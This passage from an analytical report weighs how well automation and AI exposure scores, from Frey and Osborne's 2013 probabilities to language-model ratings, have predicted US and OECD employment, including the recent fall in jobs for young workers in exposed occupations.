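Coelli and Borland (2019) described the predictions as "anything but accurate" in an article for general readers, which was much blunter than their working paper. That is too harsh a summary of their own regressions, in which the probabilities pointed in the right direction but were weak and mostly redundant predictors.

### Longer periods

ITIF, a think tank that campaigns against alarm about automation, compared the scores with employment up to the end of 2021 and reports a correlation of 0.26. ITIF calls this a negative correlation between risk and job loss, but then says riskier occupations were slightly more likely to lose jobs, as Frey and Osborne would expect. A correlation of 0.26 means the scores account for about 7% of the variation in employment growth, compared with 2.4% in Coelli and Borland's regression. However, ITIF doesn't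 say whether it weighted occupations by employment, and the period ends in the pandemic.

ITIF puts more emphasis on two examples. Employment of insurance underwriters, which it describes as the occupation with the highest risk, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, the occupation with the lowest, fell by 8.9%. But telemarketers were at the top of Frey and Osborne's list, and their number had fallen by half in the decade to 2018, so leading with that example could have made the scores look accurate. ITIF also points out that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. That refutes the popular version of the 47% claim but doesn't show whether the scores put occupations in the right order.

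*Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, covers 2019 to 2024. Broady, Dunson and Barr started with Microsoft's lists of the 40 occupations where Copilot was most applicable and the 40 where it was least applicable. They could match 70 of these with Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and sorted them using the original cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7. The medians below are calculated from the changes they list for each occupation.

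| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 21 (58%) |
| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 11 (61%) |
| Low | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 8 (50%) |

The averages seem to give the scores decent support, at least for the low-risk group, but the last column gives much weaker support because half of the low-risk occupations also shrank. The averages are unweighted, so a few small occupations affect them a lot. Employment of prosthodontists, a dental specialty, grew by 55%, which adds more than three points to the low-risk average. Employment of models grew by 131%, and without them the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for the moderate group. Surprisingly, pay rose fastest in the high-risk group, by 26% compared with 21% and 22% in the other two, but most of this difference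 is also due to models. Without them, pay in the high-risk group rose by 23%.

These 70 occupations don't represent the other 632, because they come from the two ends of a list that Microsoft made for a different purpose, which leaves out the occupations in the middle. The years also complicate the comparison, because 2019 was the last year before the pandemic and the survey's 2024 estimates still include workplaces that BLS surveyed in 2021. Broady and colleagues don't claim that automation caused any of the changes, and they suggest reading the scores as measures of exposure rather than forecasts of decline.

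Copilot's scores were a worse guide to employment over the same period. Total employment grew by 4% in the occupations where Copilot was most applicable and fell by 1% in those where it was least applicable.

### The OECD's check across countries

Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimates for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put 14% of jobs at high risk of automation. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compares these estimates with employment in 38 broad occupations across 21 countries. From 2012 to 2019, employment grew by 6% on average in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18% in the other half.

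The OECD calls its estimates "good predictors of subsequent employment growth", and its result is the strongest in favour of any score from before ChatGPT. The OECD names six occupations that shrank. Five were in the riskier half, and the sixth, sales workers, ranked just outside it. If risk were unrelated to decline, a split at least this favourable would occur about 9% of the time.

The ranking also failed conspicuously for food preparation assistants. They ranked as the riskiest occupation, with half of their jobs at high risk, yet their employment grew faster than that of any other group except information technology professionals.

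All these figures are unweighted. Average growth across all 38 occupations was 12% without weights but 8.4% with employment weights, and the OECD doesn't report a weighted gap between the riskier and less risky halves. Employers may have hired fewer people for the risky jobs partly because fewer people were available to do them. In 2012, 74% of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13% of highly educated workers, and over the next seven years the less educated group shrank by four percentage points as a share of the working-age population. The OECD notes that supply and demand fell together, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

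The scores did not predict differences in employment growth between countries. The high-risk share of jobs ranged from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia, but employment didn't grow more slowly in countries with higher risk, even after the OECD allowed for differences in wealth, taxes and labour-market policy. It also didn't grow more slowly in countries that added more robots. This is compatible with slower growth in high-risk occupations, because automation can move jobs from one occupation to another within a country while total employment depends on demand. The OECD suggests that higher productivity may have lowered prices and supported demand.

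### Does automation itself predict job losses?

All of these tests compare scores directly with employment. If employment doesn't respond, either the jobs weren't automated or automation didn't reduce their number. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, tried to examine automation itself, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019.

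Published measures of vulnerability to future automation helped predict how automated jobs already were. Together with pay and employment, they accounted for about 15% of the variation. But 25 ordinary job features from O\*NET accounted for about 55%, and the vulnerability measures added little to them. *Automation*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which seems more typical of a 1970s factory than of machine learning. Coelli and Borland likewise found that the new scores mostly repeated what older descriptions of routine work already contained.

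Scholl and Hanson also found no change, on average, in pay or employment in jobs whose automation increased. If that is right, a score could predict automation perfectly and still fail to predict employment. Hanson reports in a later Overcoming Bias post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, that the study appeared in *Economics Letters* and that five more years of data, added by 2025, changed the results little.

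The data are limited for such a strong conclusion. There are fewer than two expert reports per job, so the measured change in a typical job's automation is the difference between one earlier rating and one later one. Errors in either rating would hide a real effect on employment. Hanson also concedes that the experts' standards may have drifted. If an office that seemed highly automated in 1999 seemed ordinary by 2019, automation could have increased greatly without the ratings showing it. The lack of a relationship is therefore a reason not to assume that automation reduces employment, but it is not good evidence that it doesn't.

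### An earlier scare about offshoring

Economists had been through a very similar episode with offshoring. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) scored 817 occupations from 0 to 100 for offshorability. He and an assistant read the O\*NET descriptions and asked whether the worker had to be near a particular U.S. location. If not, they asked whether the worker had to be near the rest of the work unit and whether that unit could move abroad. Data entry keyers and computer programmers scored 100, and child care workers scored 0.

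Blinder estimated that 22.2%, 25.6% or 29.0% of US jobs, depending on the cut-off, were potentially offshorable within "a decade or two". Like Frey and Osborne, he insisted that this was an estimate of what was possible and that only a fraction of the jobs would actually leave. He was unusually open about how subjective the scores were. A human resources professional independently scored the occupations and agreed with him in 73% of cases on whether a job was offshorable at all. A later survey, *Alternative measures of offshorability*, again put the share at roughly 25% but found that offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or layoffs.

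Blinder also compared his ranking with BLS's projections for 2004–14 and found a rank correlation of almost exactly zero. He took this as a reason to be cautious about the projections, and suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than BLS expected.

Twelve years later, in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, Ozimek (2019) matched the scores with Census Bureau data on 414 occupations. He found no relationship between offshorability and job growth over the previous decade, whether or not he weighted the occupations by size. The official projections, which ignored the ranking, seem to have been the better guide here, and their mismatch with the scores was a warning against using the scores as a forecast. The periods differ somewhat, so this isn't a direct comparison of Blinder's scores with the BLS projections.

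Work at home increased most in the occupations with the highest scores. Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do from a distance, but many employers let their American staff do it from home. Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, which runs an online market for remote work and so benefits from this conclusion, but the employment result comes from public data and anyone could repeat the analysis.

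It also hides some losses. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), a blog post quoting press coverage of the report, gives figures for 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable. Fifteen added jobs and 11 cut them. The 26 together lost fewer than 200,000 jobs, far below the millions people had feared, but their share of US employment fell because total employment grew over the decade. A test across 414 occupations can miss an effect limited to the most offshorable ones, especially since Blinder treated most occupations as impossible to offshore and didn't rank them against each other.

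### How far the defences of Frey and Osborne hold

Frey and Osborne's best-known defence is that they estimated what machines could do, not what would happen to employment. Frey told the New Statesman that whether a job at higher risk is actually automated also depends on business appetite, politics and society. This fully answers the objection that 47% of jobs haven't disappeared.

The distinction is a weaker answer to Coelli and Borland, who accept it and ask only whether riskier occupations did worse than others. Frey and Osborne's "rough timeline" does imply something about employment. If they claim only that automation is feasible, neither a decline in telemarketing nor growth in underwriting is evidence for or against them. Testing that claim would require a test of the technology itself, similar to Scholl and Hanson's but with better measurements.

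A test that stops in 2018 can't refute the scores, because their longer horizon runs to 2033 and new technology often spreads slowly at first. This defence weakens every year, and by the end of 2026 about two thirds of that horizon had passed. Job losses late in the period wouldn't necessarily vindicate the scores either. Frey and Osborne gave writers an automation probability of 0.04 and editors 0.06, and both are now among the occupations where Broady and colleagues report the highest Copilot scores. If language models cause the losses, some may fall on work that the 2013 scores rated as safe.

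One defence of the scores is that partial automation in a growing economy would lead to slower employment growth. Coelli and Borland's second regression and the OECD's 12-point gap both fit this pattern.

Technology could have caused this effect, but the effect is far smaller than it would be if machines were taking over the high-probability occupations. If the pace of 2013–18 continued for twenty years, an occupation with a probability of 1 would end up with about 21% fewer jobs than one that started at the same size with a probability of 0, but it would still have 28% more jobs than it started with.

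The slowdown also may not have been new. Office work's share of employment was falling long before 2013, and Handel found no general acceleration up to 2018. None of the employment tests described here compares each occupation's growth after 2013 with its own growth before. Without that comparison, the slower growth of high-risk occupations could be the partial effect that Frey and Osborne's defenders describe, or the continuation of an earlier decline that the scores merely reflected.

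## Do scores built for language models predict employment since 2022?

Scores built for language models predict one recent change in US employment. Since late 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the most exposed occupations and grown in less exposed ones. The scores predict very little for older workers, and researchers studying unemployment find no clear rise that began with ChatGPT. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall among young workers is due to AI.

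### Young workers in payroll records

The main evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

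0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest.

The 19% gap includes growth in the less exposed groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 in the others. By June 2026 the numbers were 51 and 47, so growth in the other groups made up for about two thirds of the loss. A young person who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer widens the gap by lowering employment in the more exposed groups and raising it in the others. Still, the overall fall of about 2% is a poor result, because employment grew in every older age group.

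Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ran regressions for each age group, using firms they could follow from 2018. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The last four columns control for other characteristics of the occupations.

| Age | No controls | Interest-rate sensitivity | Working from home | Share of graduates | All three |
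|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −15.2 | −9.1 | −8.0 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −6.2 | −6.6 | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −1.5 | −3.1 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.1 | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.9 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −2.9 |

Only the youngest group, aged 22 to 25, has a large gap. The gap would barely show in a test of all workers together, because this group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

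The cut-off matters too, though less than age does. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young workers' employment grew by 3.9 points more in the second fifth, 1.3 points less in the third, 14.5 less in the fourth and 17.9 less in the most exposed. If each fifth counts equally, the gap between "exposed" occupations and all others depends on where the line goes:

| Occupations called exposed | Gap in young workers' employment growth |
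|---|---|
| Top fifth | −14.9 points |
| Top two fifths | −17.1 |
| Top three fifths | −13.2 |
| Top four fifths | −7.5 |

The headline figure of 19% comes from the split that gives the largest gap, although labelling only the top fifth would give a gap nearly as large. Earlier versions of the study led with 13%, from a calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms and used data to July 2025. The current method gives 15% for the same date, so about two points of the increase from 13% to 19% come from the change of method and about four from a widening gap.

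### Interest rates and earlier trends

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic soon cut back. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap hardly changes when they leave out computer occupations and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. The gap also remains when they control for interest rates, but that control relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. They acknowledge that it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work.

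Employment in exposed occupations had also been falling relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of the fall to the end of a pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022. The end of the boom alone does not explain the other 17 points, because they came after that date, and the fall continued even after interest rates had levelled off and begun to decline.

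This is a good argument against a purely temporary cause, but it doesn't show that the cause is AI. Remote work and disrupted schooling could also do lasting harm to young workers' prospects, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues name both as plausible contributors.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They used unemployment insurance records up to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. In the groups exposed to AI, this chance began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT appeared to have had a large effect when the model left out interest rates, but when they allowed interest rates to affect exposed and unexposed groups differently, the period after the release added almost no explanatory power.

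Benefit claims are a poor test of the payroll result, however. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not dismissing more of them, and graduates who aren't hired often can't claim benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already taking a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, months before ChatGPT's release. They were also taking a smaller share of well-paid jobs, so their difficulty finding work wasn't confined to exposed jobs.

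The two teams therefore agree that the deterioration began before ChatGPT, and disagree mainly about why it continued. The latest months are the hardest to explain by interest rates, and only the payroll study covers them. Its records run to June 2026, while the LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024.

### How large is the gap outside ADP's clients?

ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore made the same comparison in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.5 to +1.1. The gap in ADP's records over the same period was 13.2 points.

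The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in ADP's records and 21.3 in the survey. They conflict in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did 7.4 points worse in ADP's records but 24.5 points better in the survey. Some of the conflict may come from the Census Bureau's new method of weighting the 2024 survey. Without weights, the overall survey gap grows from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

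The decline among young workers in private office industries is therefore fairly well supported. The 19% figure is a poor estimate for the whole economy, where the gap was probably much smaller, at least up to 2024.

### Unemployment has hardly responded

Anthropic tested its observed exposure score against unemployment in the Current Population Survey, using a method called difference-in-differences:

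effect = change in unemployment among exposed workers − change among unexposed workers

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession, but not a shock that mainly hits office work. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no exposure. They found that unemployment had risen slightly more among the exposed workers since ChatGPT's release, but they couldn't distinguish the difference from zero.

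The test could detect a change in unemployment of about one percentage point, or about a third of the exposed group's rate of about 3%. The result rules out a doubling, as happened to US unemployment in the recession of 2007–09, but not a rise of less than about a third.

Unemployment among exposed workers was flat or fell relative to that of other workers at every cut-off Anthropic tried, from the median to the 95th percentile of exposure. If AI had put the most exposed workers out of work, the effect should have been larger at higher cut-offs, although those also leave fewer workers to study.

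The payroll gap is compatible with the lack of a detected unemployment effect. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the exposed workforce and their employment is 19% too low. The missing jobs would equal 1.5% of the exposed workforce. If half of the people who would have held them were unemployed and had previously worked in an exposed occupation, the exposed group's unemployment rate would rise by about 0.8 points, too little for Anthropic to detect. The real rise would probably be smaller, because many of them would have other jobs, be in education or have no previous occupation.

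Hiring is a more sensitive measure. Anthropic counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The rate at which they started exposed jobs averaged 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while the rate for workers over 25 did not fall. The 14% is barely statistically significant, and Anthropic looked at several outcomes, so it would be weak evidence alone, but it is more convincing alongside the payroll records, which show the same fall in hiring at the same age using a different score.

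EIG had found little effect in August 2025. Using the Felten score, it reported that between 2022 and early 2025 unemployment rose by 0.30 points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. By the formula above, exposed workers did 0.64 points better. They weren't leaving the labour force or moving to less exposed occupations more often than before. Unemployment had risen slowly among young workers and recent graduates, whether or not they were in exposed jobs.

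With two of its five exposure measures, however, EIG found a small effect in the other direction. Between 2022–23 and 2024–25, unemployment in the most exposed group rose relative to everyone else by about 0.2 points with the Eloundou ratings and 0.3 with those of Eisfeldt and colleagues. AI models produced both sets of ratings using similar rules, so the two results aren't really independent. Effects this small are well below what Anthropic could detect, so its result doesn't contradict them.

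### AI exposure or cognitive work?

The share of graduates in an occupation makes more difference than any other control in the payroll study. It cuts the gap for young workers from 17.9 points to 9.1, and the smaller estimate is only weakly significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see two possible reasons. Language models may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education, in which case the control removes part of AI's real effect. Or something else may have damaged the job market for graduates, which would make the smaller estimate more accurate.

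It is hard to tell these apart because the scores are so closely related to cognitive work in general. Rai compared them with indices of the cognitive and manual abilities that 773 occupations require:

| Correlation with | Felten score | Eloundou score |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | +0.85 | +0.70 |
| Manual abilities | −0.91 | −0.83 |
| Routine task intensity | −0.33 | −0.30 |

The amount of manual ability an occupation needs accounts, by itself, for 83% of the variation in the Felten score and 69% in the Eloundou score. Both scores are associated with higher pay, but the association reverses when Rai controls for cognitive content. Controlling for routine task intensity barely changes the association with pay, so the scores don't just reproduce the older distinction between routine and non-routine work.

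Scores built for language models should correlate with cognitive work, because that is the work language models do. But the correlation is a problem when researchers compare exposed with unexposed occupations, because they are then largely comparing office work with manual work. Anything else that hurt young office workers after 2022 will look like an effect of AI. Rai's controls concern pay, so they don't show that the payroll gap would disappear, but the graduate control suggests that part of it might.

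Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate conversations in which Claude does a task (automated use) from those in which it helps a person do it. One standard deviation more automated use was associated with a fall of about 10% in young workers' employment. Neither helping use nor total use had a clear relationship with employment. A slump in all cognitive work doesn't obviously explain why the kind of use would matter so much. But automated use may be more common in the simple, well-documented tasks that firms give to beginners, and firms could have cut beginners' jobs for other reasons.

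### Which jobs are the most exposed?

Scores often differ on which occupations are most exposed. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners are among the highest in the Felten score, while computer programmers and customer service representatives rank highest in Anthropic's. A score by the economist Michael Webb, based on the overlap between AI patents and job tasks, is almost uncorrelated with both the Felten and Eloundou scores. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) introduces a score that is negatively correlated with Frey and Osborne's and with an early one by Felten and colleagues. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, report that when newer AI models applied the Eloundou rules, their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix cognitive and physical tasks.

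Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other scores, and young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% with each. These results support the original finding, but three of the five scores come from Felten and colleagues, and Rai found a correlation of 0.86 between the Felten and Eloundou scores. A similar result with Webb's score would have been stronger evidence, because that score isn't closely related to cognitive work.

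In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) argue for combining scores. They measured unemployment risk for each state and month from 2010 to 2020, again using benefit claims by broad occupational group.

| What the model includes | Variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probability | 0.1% |
| Arntz and colleagues' probability, the best single score | 10.7% |
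| All scores together | 29.8% |
| Skills, education, state, year and month | 57.4% |
| The same, plus all scores | 75.5% |

They conclude that no single score is reliable and that the scores capture different parts of AI exposure. The poor results for single scores are convincing, but the case for combining scores is weaker. The data include more than 140,000 observations but only about 22 occupational groups. If each score has one value per group, twelve columns of random numbers would explain on average 57% of the variation between 22 group averages. Cross-validation, in which researchers test a model on data they held back, guards against such chance fits only if they hold back whole groups.

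A score can also "predict" unemployment risk in the wrong direction. In the model that contains only the scores, higher language-model exposure goes with lower unemployment risk. That isn't surprising, since office workers are usually less likely to be unemployed than builders. So a high share of explained variation isn't evidence that AI causes job losses. The data also end before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show which scores have predicted unemployment risk since then.

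### Ratings from early 2023

Much of this research uses the Eloundou ratings, which reflect what language models could do in early 2023. A task counts as directly exposed if a model could speed it up enough with at most 2,000 words of input and no access to recent facts. Today's agents can search the web, use office software and work through long tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that the ratings need updating, but researchers were still using them in 2026 to define the exposed groups.

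Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate the tasks again in 2026, assuming an agent that can browse and use ordinary office programs. Six of the seven rated more tasks as directly exposed than the 2023 ratings had. But the share of tasks that would need additional software or image processing fell from 41% to between 12% and 24%, and average exposure across occupations fell from 0.345 to 0.297. The average was 0.245 after the researchers adjusted the new scores to match actual use of Claude.

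This doesn't show that AI became less capable. The new raters were also given news reports, research and descriptions of working conditions, which lowered their scores. When they rated the tasks without this material, the average task scored a third higher than in 2023. The raters were also fairly small open models, which may misjudge what the leading systems can do.

Some occupations' scores changed greatly between the 2023 ratings and the adjusted 2026 scores. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. The overall ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two sets. Updating the ratings would therefore probably not reverse the results of a comparison between broad groups of occupations, but it could easily change the label on a particular job.

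The number of workers called exposed is much less stable. It depends on the half weight that Eloundou and colleagues gave to tasks needing additional software, and no data can show whether a half is right. Mouchel and colleagues tried other weights, keeping a cut-off of 0.5 for the occupation as a whole:

| Weight for tasks that need more software | Exposed workers, 2023 ratings | Exposed workers, adjusted 2026 ratings |
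|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

The newer ratings therefore classify more workers as at risk than the old ones do at a weight of 0, and fewer at a weight of 0.5 or 1.

Outdated ratings could also make a real effect of AI look smaller. If agents can now do work that models couldn't do in 2023, some of the occupations they affect will still be in the less exposed comparison group. Job losses caused by AI in that group would narrow the measured gap.
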